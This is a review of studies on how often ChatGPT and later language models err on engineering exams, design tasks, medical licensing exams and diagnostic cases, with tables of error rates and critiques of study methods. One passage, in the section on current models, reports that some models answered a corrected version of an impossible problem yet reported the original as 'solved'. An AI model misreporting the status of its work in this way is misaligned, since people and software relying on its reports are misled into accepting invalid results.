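Replacing one GPT-3.5 model with another removed six errors, while moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 removed only one. With the refined prompt, GPT-4's lead grew to six errors. In the finance exams, worked examples had narrowed the gap, so a better prompt does not always widen the newer model's lead.

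### Civil and structural engineering: GPT-4 against Bard

Naser and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. On the 79 FE questions, GPT-4 got 23 wrong and Bard got 48 wrong. On the 39 PE questions, GPT-4 got 21 wrong and Bard got 23 wrong. The team described some of the drawings in text but dropped many PE questions because their drawings were too intricate to describe.

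Both chatbots answered every FE question on ethics correctly and every one on structural design incorrectly. Structural design is central to the PE exam, which may partly explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on that exam.

### Mechanical engineering: the free version against GPT-4

In a small head-to-head study, Frenkel and Emara started with 100 questions but could put only 47 entirely into text. They asked each of these in a new chat, once with a free account and once with a GPT-4 subscription.

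| Subject | Questions | Wrong, free version | Wrong, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material properties | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Thermodynamics | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability and statistics | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ethics | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fluid mechanics | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Measurement and controls | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical design | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Engineering economics | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 3 | 1 | 0 |
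| Dynamics | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heat transfer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mechanics of materials | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **47** | **23** | **11** |

GPT-4 made about half as many errors overall as the free version of ChatGPT, but no fewer in material properties and thermodynamics. Many of those questions need a value from a table or chart that exam candidates would have but ChatGPT did not. GPT-4 usually replied that it needed more information. In the other subjects, the error rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 49% for the free version.

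The free version got 17 of the 39 multiple-choice questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 9 wrong. Of the five fill-in-the-blank questions, the free version got four wrong and GPT-4 got two wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a wrong calculation sometimes still led to the right answer. On the one mechanics of materials question, the free version calculated 2,646.75, which was not an option, and chose the correct answer, 1,320, which it wrongly described as the closest.

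No statics questions remained after 53 questions were omitted, although statics, the study of forces on things that don't move, accounts for at least 9 of the 110 questions on the real exam. If the omitted questions counted as errors, GPT-4's error rate would rise from 23% to 64% and the free version's from 49% to 76%. If GPT-4 guessed blindly on them, its error rate would be roughly 51%. Frenkel and Emara concluded that neither version was likely to pass.

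Lecturers who included questions with images in the score reported much worse results. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), GPT-3.5 scored 20 out of 100 in a third-year solid mechanics course, where questions with images went unanswered.

### Four kinds of mistake

The teams describe similar mistakes but did not count how often each kind occurred. These examples come from Frenkel and Emara, some of them from 13 extra questions that Frenkel had written for university exams:

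| Kind of mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong method | The free version calculated the number that separates smooth flow from turbulent flow, then wrote that the question hadn't specified the type of flow |
| Arithmetic | Both versions wrote the correct expression for a heat transfer coefficient, which comes to 16.7. GPT-4 answered 10.2 and the free version 1.36 |
| Unit conversion | The free version correctly found a wavelength of 29 nanometres, then reported it as 29 micrometres, a thousand times too long |
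| Missing table | GPT-4 knew the method for a thermodynamics problem but lacked the property data |

Naser and colleagues print a complete GPT-4 solution that contains an arithmetic mistake. The problem is to find the greatest bending stress in a beam 20 feet long, 4 inches wide and 12 inches high, supported at each end. The beam carries 200 pounds per foot along its length and another 1,000 pounds in the middle.

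GPT-4 correctly calculated the bending moment (the turning effect of the loads) as 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 pound-feet, or 180,000 pound-inches. Next it needed the moment of inertia, which measures how well the beam's cross-section resists bending:

I = width × height³ / 12 = 4 × 12³ / 12 = 576 in⁴

GPT-4 wrote the formula for I correctly but left out the division by 12, so it answered 4 × 12³ = 6,912. The next steps divide I by half the height, then divide the moment by the result. With the correct I, the stress is 180,000 / 96 = 1,875 pounds per square inch. GPT-4 got 180,000 / 1,152 = 156.25, a twelfth of the true stress. An engineer who trusted that answer could approve a beam that was far too weak.

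Naser and colleagues also print two FE solutions that they call "clear and concise", but both contain smaller errors. GPT-4 gave the area under a curve as 7,866.25 when it is 7,886.25, and the combined size of three forces as 6.17 newtons when it is 6.05. Exam questions ask which option is "most nearly" right, so answers this close could still earn the mark. The multiple-choice error rate therefore probably understates how often GPT-4 miscalculated.

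A language model predicts the digits of an answer the same way it predicts words, so a long expression gives it many chances to make a mistake. Pursnani and colleagues found that GPT-4 could get a calculation right by writing a short program to do it, much as a calculator had helped it with accounting.

### Fifty courses at a Swiss university

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) draws on 5,579 questions collected from past exams and assignments in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. About 62% were multiple choice and the rest needed written answers. The courses included biology, chemistry, physics and computer science, so the results cover science as well as engineering.

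The team put every question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eight different prompts. These ranged from the plain question to an instruction to imagine several experts working through it together. This gave several possible scores for GPT-4:

| Answer that counts | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| "Think step by step" prompt | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| Most common result across the eight prompts | 65.8% | 34.2% |
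| Best result across the eight prompts | 85.1% | 14.9% |

The paper's main figure, 65.8% correct, comes from the vote and gives GPT-4 an error rate of 34.2%. A student who typed in each question once, with no special instruction, would have got 44% wrong. GPT-3.5's error rate by the same vote was 47.8%, so GPT-4 made about 28% fewer errors.

For the 85.1% figure, a question counts as correct if any of the eight prompts produced the right answer, and written work gets the highest of its eight marks. A student would need to recognise the best of the eight answers to get this score. It is also a weak test of the model on multiple-choice questions, because eight independent blind guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time. In one computer science course with 229 multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on this measure (88.2% against 85.2%) but much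 lower in the vote (52.0% against 66.8%).

GPT-4 also marked the written answers, comparing each with the official solution and awarding 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0 points. To check its marking, 28 teachers marked 3,732 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4's average mark was only about 2.75% higher than theirs, but it gave the same mark as the teachers less than half the time. In software engineering, GPT-4 gave its own step-by-step answers 85.9%, while the teachers gave them 62.2%.

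The choice of marker also changed the apparent gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On the step-by-step answers, the gain was 10.7 points when GPT-4 marked them and 5.8 when the teachers did. With the other prompt that the teachers checked, it was 9.3 points when GPT-4 marked and 11.6 when the teachers did, so GPT-4's marking did not consistently favour the newer version.

Borges and colleagues excluded about 57% of the material they had collected, including questions with diagrams, and left out projects and laboratory work. They believe that excluding the questions with diagrams raised the scores. Both versions did worst on mathematical derivations. GPT-4 would have passed four of the five first-year engineering courses in the sample with a pass mark of 50%, and two with a pass mark of 70%.

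### A whole control course

Projects can sharply lower a course grade. In autumn 2024, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, used free ChatGPT for about 115 pieces of work in a third-year aerospace course at the University of Illinois on control, the methods that keep an aircraft or spacecraft stable. They refer to the model as GPT-4, but it was probably GPT-4o, which OpenAI had opened to free users in May 2024.

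| Part of the course | Points ChatGPT lost | Points the class lost on average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Exams | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| Projects | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| Whole course | 17.8% | 15.0% |

ChatGPT and the average student both earned a B. ChatGPT did better than the class on exams but lost nearly twice as many points on projects. Its project code basically worked, but it handled errors badly and its parts didn't fit together well. Its reports gave very precise numbers without justifying them. In AlphaGalileo's *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*, Puthumanaillam cites "quasi periodic oscillations", a term that appeared nowhere in the course. The Nikolic study had found a similar weakness on larger projects in early 2023.

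The table shows ChatGPT's best results. To get them, the team pasted in the relevant lecture notes and allowed several attempts, and the homework website showed immediately whether an answer was right. On numerical homework, ChatGPT lost 10.7% of the points this way, compared with 17.6% when the team uploaded a screenshot and took the first answer.

### Current models on problems and designs

Newer models can read diagrams, so researchers can include questions that depend on them. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering, 40% of which depended on a figure. GPT-5 got 15.6% of the text questions wrong and 26.9% of those with figures, or 20.1% overall. The researchers used GPT-5 through Perplexity, a search service, without turning off its web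 search, so it may have looked up some answers.

Other recent results vary with the kind of problem. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which has more than 57,000 items in nine engineering fields, concluded that leading models were reliable enough to help with engineering questions. A month earlier, in *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on homework and exam problems that science and engineering lecturers had used repeatedly. The best, a Google model, got 40% wrong. Models could often answer the separate steps of a problem but lost track of intermediate results over a long solution. In *EngiBench* (2025), accuracy fell as tasks moved from recalling facts to open-ended modelling.

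Yang and Wang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 52 standard mechanics problems in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, and it solved them all. They also wrote 25 harder problems that combine two kinds of behaviour textbooks treat separately, such as a metal part that springs back in some places and bends permanently in others. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, got 9 of the 25 wrong.

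They then tested whether models would reject questions that have no valid answer. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 millimetres, but the question gives a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres downward. GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems and GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Three recent models from Anthropic, a rival company, failed to reject 12 between them. In 11 of those cases the model pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected version, but still reported the original problem as "solved". Software that read only the final status would have treated the result as valid.

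Design work is much harder for these models. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested them on 26 engineering tasks with fixed pass criteria. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score but passed only five tasks, a failure rate of 81%. It submitted valid designs for all 16 design tasks, but only two were good enough to pass. Each task cost about $37 and took nearly all the time allowed.

Language models can do better when they are improving an existing part and can see the results of each attempt. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a general-purpose model redesigned a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, by changing about 1,650 values in its computer drawing. With 15 simulations and $19 of computing, it reduced the strain measure it was optimising by a third. Industrial optimisation software, starting from the same design, reduced it by a tenth. The researchers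 measured improvement over the original stent, not whether the new one was fit for a patient, so there is no error rate to compare with the others.

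## Medical examinations and their pooled results, from 2023

In *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues pooled 45 studies of national licensing exams from 17 countries and regions. They left out 137 studies of exams in single medical specialties and 23 studies of exams for dentists, nurses and pharmacists.

### Pooled results for licensing exams

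Liu and colleagues averaged the multiple-choice results for each version separately:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in the average | 25 | 29 |
| Average accuracy (95% range) | 58% (53% to 63%) | 81% (78% to 84%) |
| Average error rate | 42% | 19% |
| Heterogeneity (I²) | 95% | 93% |
| Studies reporting a pass or a satisfactory result | 10 of 26 | 26 of 29 |
| Studies in which it beat medical students | 4 of 14 | 13 of 17 |

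The error rate fell by 23 percentage points, a relative error reduction of 55%.

Only 14 of the 45 studies tested both versions. Twelve tested GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, and 15 tested GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5, so the two averages come from partly different exams. If the exams that only GPT-3.5 took were harder, as could well be the case, some of the 23-point difference would reflect the exams and not the models. *Evaluating the Potential and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 and 4.0* (Jaleel, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) lists a team that tested GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, on the Chinese licensing exams of 2021 and 2022. GPT-3.5 got 54% and 64% wrong.

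Comparing the versions within each study avoids this problem. The two reviews together report both scores for at least eight of the 14 studies. GPT-4's lead ranges from 9 points on a Peruvian exam to 38 on a Japanese one, with an unweighted average of about 25, so the pooled gap of 23 points is probably about right.

The high I² values reflect a wide spread of results. GPT-4's scores run from 52% to 100%, and the 100% comes from a British test of only 20 questions. The 52% comes from the Korean licensing exam for doctors of traditional Korean medicine. The subject is a likelier reason for the low score than partly random answers, the explanation Liu and colleagues give, because much of the teaching material is in Korean and may not be online. The Korean team raised the score to 66% by explaining the Chinese terms, translating the questions into English, adding exam instructions and taking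 the most consistent answer.

### Language and prompts

Translating questions into English helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4. On 1,105 questions from Iranian licensing exams, GPT-3.5 got 64% wrong in the original language and about 38% wrong in English. GPT-4 gained less than 9 percentage points from translation in each of the seven studies that tested this, and usually 5 or less.

GPT-4's measured improvement over GPT-3.5 depends on the language of the test. On 100 questions from the Chinese exam, GPT-4 led by 28 percentage points in Chinese (84% against 56%) but by only 10 in English (86% against 76%). Much of its advantage on that exam came from understanding Chinese better.

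GPT-4 also did better on exams from English-speaking countries, with an average error rate of 14% compared with 20% elsewhere. GPT-3.5's averages were almost the same for both groups. Local law and practice may be the main cause of GPT-4's gap. On the Japanese exam, for example, ChatGPT chose euthanasia as an answer, which is illegal there. The wording of the questions is probably not the main cause, since translation barely helped GPT-4.

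Prompts seemed to help both versions. GPT-3.5's average error rate was 46% in studies without a prompt and 32% in studies with one. GPT-4's was 21% without a prompt and 15% with one. Most of these prompts were as simple as telling ChatGPT that it was an experienced clinician. But these averages again come from separate studies, which may have differed in other ways.

Better evidence comes from *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants*, whose researchers gave several versions the same medical school exams with and without a prompt. These are the error rates on the midterm questions that tested memory:

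| Version | Without a prompt | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| o1 | 2.6% | 4.2% |

The prompt removed about a quarter of the errors for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and none for the newer models. It also narrowed GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 24 points to 18. The effect was not reliable even for GPT-3.5, which did slightly worse with the prompt on the final exam's application questions.

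### Long questions, pictures and open answers

Two studies in Liu and colleagues' review found that GPT-3.5 made more mistakes as questions got longer. Three studies looked for the same effect in GPT-4 and did not find it. Question difficulty affected both versions in seven of the eight studies that examined it. In the eighth, three medical students rated the difficulty.

Only four studies reported accuracy on questions with images, and their results ranged from 13.1% to 100%. The 100% came from a test of just three questions. The 13.1% came from a Spanish team, which got 26% after translating the questions into English. A Japanese team gave 108 questions to GPT-4, which got 35 wrong with the images and 30 wrong with the text alone. In Chile, the version of GPT-4 built to read images also did slightly worse than the ordinary version. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither test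 suggests that GPT-4 could make much use of medical images at the time.

As in engineering, leaving out image questions can change the result. Two teams gave GPT-3.5 the 2022 Spanish exam for entry to specialist training, known as the MIR. One reported 51.4% correct (108 of 210 questions). The other reported 63.2% (115 of 182) after leaving out 25 image questions and three others. The number of correct answers differed by only seven.

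Liu and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT did significantly worse on open questions than on multiple choice, but the evidence for this is weak. Only four studies compared the two formats, and two of them found no disadvantage for open questions. The American licensing test by Kung's team is one of the other two, but its own error rates were mostly lower on open questions.

### What a risk ratio of 1.36 means

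Jaleel and colleagues pooled results from licensing exams and residency exams, which test doctors during specialist training. The studies they included date from January 2023 to July 2024, so many of them also appear in the earlier review.

| Type of exam | GPT-3.5 error rate | GPT-4 error rate | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 39.2% | 18.2% | 54% |
| Residency | 42.3% | 27.8% | 34% |

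The risk ratio is GPT-4's share of correct answers divided by GPT-3.5's share in the same study. Pooled across the studies that tested both versions, it is 1.36, with a 95% range of 1.30 to 1.43.

The ratio describes the rise in correct answers, so the number of errors avoided depends on where GPT-3.5 started:

| GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy at a ratio of 1.36 | Errors avoided per 100 questions | Relative error reduction |
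|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 61.2% | 16 | 29% |
| 58.6% (the review's overall average) | 79.7% | 21 | 51% |
| 70% | 95.2% | 25 | 84% |

On the average exam, GPT-4 made about half as many errors as GPT-3.5. GPT-4's score can't be about 1.36 times GPT-3.5's on every exam, because it would exceed 100% wherever GPT-3.5 scored above about 73.5%.

The ratio was 1.42 for licensing exams and 1.31 for residency exams. By subject, it was lowest in ophthalmology, at 1.24, where many questions depend on images. The three Japanese licensing studies had a ratio of 1.61. GPT-3.5 did badly in Japanese, which left more room for improvement.

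The review contains several mistakes. Its abstract gives GPT-3.5 an accuracy of 60.8% on licensing exams and 57.7% on residency exams, but its results section swaps these figures. The swap has little effect on the conclusions, as the relative error reductions become 57% for licensing and 29% for residency. Jaleel and colleagues also give the number of studies as 53 in one place and 66 in another. Their introduction gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on one set of American questions as 2.5%, but their table gives 62.5%. They write that nobody had yet pooled studies to compare the versions, although they discuss Liu and colleagues' review, which had done so a year earlier.

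### Single exams

The averages hide large differences between exams. Each of these studies gave the same questions to both versions:

| Exam | Questions | GPT-3.5 error rate | GPT-4 error rate | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish rheumatology questions | 143 | 33.6% | 6.3% | 81% |
| Brazilian Progress Test | 333 | 31.6% | 12.8% | 59% |
| Polish final medical exam | 196 | 49.5% | 22.4% | 55% |
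| Japanese nursing exam | 237 | 40.1% | 20.3% | 49% |
| UK neurology specialty exam | 69 | 43% | 36% | 16% |

The Polish result comes from *Comparison of the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Versus Medical Professionals* by Jaworski, Jasiński and colleagues (2024). They entered the questions in Polish in April 2024. GPT-4 passed, while GPT-3.5 fell about 5 points short of the 56% pass mark. An earlier team found error rates of 45.2% for GPT-3.5 and 20.4% for GPT-4 on 585 questions from the Polish final exam. The close agreement between the two studies suggests the improvement on this exam was real and fairly stable.

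GPT-4 did not improve in every subject. It got 5 of the 14 psychiatry questions wrong, while GPT-3.5 got 3 wrong, though with so few questions this could be chance. Jaworski and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to rate its confidence in each answer from one to five. GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings when it was right, but GPT-4's ratings were about the same for right and wrong answers, so they would not have helped a student spot its mistakes.

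*Assessing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* (Kaneda, Takahashi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models' answers on the Japanese nursing exam. GPT-4 corrected 58 of GPT-3.5's 95 mistakes and missed the other 37 questions too. It also got 11 questions wrong that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, for a net gain of 47. GPT-4 passed both parts of the exam and GPT-3.5 failed both. Neither solved the one mathematical problem.

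The UK neurology result, which Jaleel and colleagues list, is the weakest improvement in the table. The score rose from 57% to 64% on 69 questions, or about five more correct answers. That difference is too small to show that GPT-4 was better on this exam, but it doesn't show that the versions were equal either.

### A significant difference that disappeared

In *Comparative Performance of Medical Students, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.0*, Alessi, Gomes and colleagues (2025) tested both versions on Progress Tests, which Brazilian medical students take in every year of their course. GPT-3.5 scored 68.4% and GPT-4 scored 87.2%, while final-year students averaged 60.9%. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold (P = .03).

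Alessi and colleagues made seven comparisons, one overall and one for each of six subjects. Making more comparisons makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies each P value by the number of comparisons. After this correction, the overall P value rose from .03 to .20 and was no longer significant. Only the results for basic sciences and for gynaecology and obstetrics stayed significant.

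The paper's own counts make it very unlikely that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5. Across the six subjects, GPT-4 correctly answered 81 questions that GPT-3.5 had missed, and missed 19 that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. If the versions were equally good, each of these 100 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 81 or more would favour GPT-4 less than once in a billion tries. The statistical test probably compared average scores instead of individual answers, which would have discarded most of the evidence. The correction to the P value was reasonable, but the uncorrected value was already far too high.

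### The nine questions GPT-4 missed

Madrid-García, Rosales-Rosado and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, tested the May 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 143 rheumatology questions from 14 years of the Spanish MIR exam. They asked each question in Spanish and added "Justify your answer". GPT-3.5 answered 48 questions incorrectly and GPT-4 answered 9 incorrectly.

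GPT-3.5 missed all nine questions that GPT-4 missed. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, GPT-3.5 would have missed about three of the nine. On seven of them, both versions chose the same wrong option. Some of these questions may simply be hard, or the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Some answers in the key may also be outdated, since the oldest questions date from 2010 and medical advice changes.

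GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to 102 questions, and seven of those answers (6.9%) were wrong. On the 41 questions where they disagreed, GPT-4 was wrong twice (4.9%). Agreement with GPT-3.5 was therefore no reason to trust GPT-4 more, which matters to anyone who checks one version's answer against the other's.

GPT-4 got 12% of the factual questions and 3% of the patient cases wrong, although with so few mistakes the difference could be due to chance. Six rheumatologists rated the reasoning behind each answer on a five-point scale. The median of their average ratings was 4.5 for GPT-3.5 and 4.67 for GPT-4, a small gap compared with the difference in accuracy. But a quarter of GPT-3.5's answers had an average rating of 2.33 or lower, while the same cutoff for GPT-4 was 4.5. The rheumatologists warned that both versions sometimes justified false statements in a convoluted way that could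 mislead a student.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-4o

In *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* (2025), Souto, Fernandes and colleagues tested GPT-4 in September 2023 and GPT-4o a year later on the same 1,041 questions from Brazilian exams for entry to specialist training. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 85.9%, so errors fell by about a quarter, from 195 to 147.

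The two models missed 92 of the same questions, so GPT-4o corrected 103 of GPT-4's mistakes and made 55 new ones. This change was much less one-sided than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the Brazilian Progress Test.

Souto and colleagues then gave the 92 questions to three reasoning models. The model o1-preview got 53% right, o3 got 48% and o4-mini-high got 36%. These scores are hard to compare with the others, because the reasoning models were given only questions that the older models had failed, and they might have missed some of the other 949. The newest models did not score highest, but the margins of error are about 10 points, so the ranking of o1-preview and o3 could be chance.

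### GPT-5 and later models

Researchers have since tested GPT-5 on standard question sets and on specialty exams. All the figures here are error rates:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing-style questions | | 9.0% or 11.2% | 4.2% or 4.4% |
| MedMCQA, a large set of medical questions | | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| Medical physics, 150 questions | | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Japanese oral radiology, 149 questions | 32.2% | | 23.5% |
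| Polish cardiology, 120 questions | 22.5% | | 20.8% |
| Polish endocrinology, 119 questions | | | 23.5% |

The two sets of MedQA figures come from *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) and *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025). They agree closely on GPT-5 and differ by about 2 points on GPT-4o. In both, GPT-5 made less than half as many errors as GPT-4o. MedQA has been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

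*Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) included smaller versions of GPT-5 in its medical physics test. GPT-5-mini got 13.3% wrong and beat GPT-4o, but GPT-5-nano got 26.7% wrong. A score reported for "GPT-5" without a size could be for any of these versions.

Specialty exams show smaller gains. *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology* tested three generations of ChatGPT on the same Japanese questions, and errors fell from 89 with GPT-3.5 to 48 with GPT-4 and 35 with GPT-5. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, GPT-5 answered only two more questions correctly than the older version on the Polish cardiology exam. The 153 doctors who took that exam got 27.5% wrong on average. In gastroenterology, *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* found no significant difference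 between the models, and both were too confident in their wrong answers. In endocrinology, *Assessment of the Ability of the ChatGPT-5 Model* found that GPT-5 still missed 28 questions.

In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* (2025), GPT-5's error rate was at most 5% in physics, biology and statistics but 25% in gynaecological cancers. Its largest improvement over GPT-4 was on questions about radiation dose, where the error rate fell from 40.6% to 12.5%.

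General exams are now nearly too easy to tell the best models apart. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on the January 2026 Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran the models in 12 set-ups that differed in prompt and reasoning effort. The best set-up missed 44 of 839 questions, an error rate of 5.2%. All 12 got the same 81% of questions right, so only the other 19% could distinguish them.

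The researchers also checked whether the models struggled with the questions that human candidates found hard. The correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that people and models ranked the questions identically. A person who answers the hard questions correctly can usually answer the easy ones too, but this is much less true of the models. A 5% error rate is therefore weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. Questions with images remained harder, even when the researchers supplied the images.

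Researchers do not appear to have published a medical exam score for a GPT-6 model. The health tests OpenAI lists for its October 2026 update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna include HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, but no licensing exam.

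## Diagnosis, drug advice and references in healthcare, from 2023

By mid-2023 GPT-4 was passing most of the medical licensing exams that researchers gave it, but results on other medical tasks varied far more. In diagnosis, ChatGPT's error rate ranged from 5% of cases in one study to 83% in another. The model version explains part of that range, but the choice of cases and the marking rules matter at least as much.

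### One hundred published children's cases

The 83% error rate comes from a test by Barile and colleagues at Cohen Children's Medical Center in New York, published in JAMA Pediatrics in January 2024. They gave ChatGPT 100 case challenges, descriptions of real patients that medical journals print as puzzles for doctors. They asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and a final diagnosis. Two doctors compared the answers with the published diagnoses and marked 17 as correct, 72 as incorrect and 11 as related but too broad.

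The error rate is 83% if the broad answers count as errors and 72% if they don't. With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

The team tested GPT-3.5, although some news reports said it was GPT-4. The Hill's *ChatGPT incorrectly diagnosed more than 8 in 10 pediatric case studies* and Live Science's *Want to ask ChatGPT about your kid's symptoms?* both give the version as GPT-3.5, as do two later journal papers, *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Physicians in General Medical Knowledge* and *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* (Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues, 2025). The 83% error rate was therefore not measured on GPT-4, which had been on sale for more than nine months when the paper came out.

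In one case, a teenager with autism had a rash and stiff joints. ChatGPT diagnosed an immune disorder affecting blood clotting, but the patient had scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C that can follow from the very restricted diet some autistic people eat. In another, a baby had a draining abscess on the neck. ChatGPT diagnosed a cyst, but the published answer was a syndrome that also affects the kidneys and ears, so a doctor who accepted ChatGPT's diagnosis might never have checked the baby's kidneys.

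Axios' *ChatGPT had a high error rate for pediatric cases* (2024) reported that 56.7% of ChatGPT's wrong answers belonged to the same organ system as the correct diagnosis. Such answers could help a doctor choose a specialist, but not a treatment.

### Why case challenges are harder than ordinary patients

Journals pick case challenges because they are difficult. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* describes them as more complex than ordinary clinical vignettes, with red herrings and other distractors to test the reader.

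Doctors also find published cases hard. Hirosawa, Kawamura and colleagues (2023) cite a diagnostic error rate of 2% among outpatients in one hospital's general internal medicine department in *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*. They gave 52 published cases from another such department to three experienced doctors, whose first choice of diagnosis was wrong half the time. Barile's team did not test any doctors on the 100 children's cases, so we don't know how paediatricians would have scored. The published diagnoses came from doctors who had treated the patients, which is much easier than diagnosing from a page of text.

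*Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy* compares GPT-4's errors on sample questions for the American medical licensing exam with its errors on published case reports, one of each for 63 diseases. GPT-4 got 9 of the exam questions wrong (14.3%) and 16 of the case reports (25.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. It could offer up to three diagnoses for each case report. Counting only the first, it got 30 wrong (47.6%).

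### Difficult adult cases

In June 2023 Kanjee and colleagues reported in JAMA that GPT-4's top diagnosis was correct in 39% of 70 difficult cases, and that its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 64%. Its error rate was therefore 61% for the top diagnosis and 36% for the full list. Again, no doctors took the test for comparison.

Two other teams used the case records of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as teaching puzzles. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* tested GPT-3.5 on 40 records from 2022. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 75 consecutive records.

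| Cases | Version | Top diagnosis wrong | Correct diagnosis missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hospital records | GPT-3.5 | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| 75 hospital records | GPT-3.5 | 80% | 52% |
| 75 hospital records | GPT-4 | 78% | 32% |
| 70 cases in the JAMA study | GPT-4 | 61% | 36% |

The middle two rows compare the versions on the same cases. GPT-4 included the correct diagnosis in its list 20 percentage points more often, but ranked it first only 2 points more often.

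GPT-3.5 listed 30 possible diagnoses on average and GPT-4 about 15, close to the hospital doctors' 17. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, so GPT-4's 20-point lead probably understates its advantage.

In the study with 40 records, GPT-3.5 listed the correct diagnosis in 17 cases. When the team asked it to narrow its list to the most likely diagnosis, it discarded the correct one in 6 of those 17.

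Hirosawa's team removed the problem of list length by asking both versions for exactly ten diagnoses. They tested the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT on the 52 cases from their own department at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. The three doctors, who worked elsewhere, divided the cases between them and wrote their own lists of ten without looking anything up. These are the error rates:

| Answer that counts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Doctors |
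|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis only | 57.7% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Any of the first five | 34.6% | 19.2% | 32.7% |
| Any of the ten | 26.9% | 17.3% | 25.0% |

In the case of a 68-year-old man who fell ill after diving, GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis, decompression sickness, first. GPT-3.5 and the doctor both ranked it second, behind a gas bubble in the bloodstream, so their answers counted as wrong under the strictest rule and right under the other two.

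Hirosawa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or between either version and the doctors. With 52 cases, GPT-4's 17-point lead over GPT-3.5 on the first diagnosis has a margin of error of about 19 points. Both versions were given the same cases, but the statistical test treated them as separate sets, which made a real difference harder to detect.

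The two markers were more generous than Barile's team had been in the children's study. They accepted a diagnosis if it was close enough to lead to prompt and appropriate treatment, whereas Barile's team counted a related but broad answer as an error.

### Multiple-choice cases and a misleading 74%

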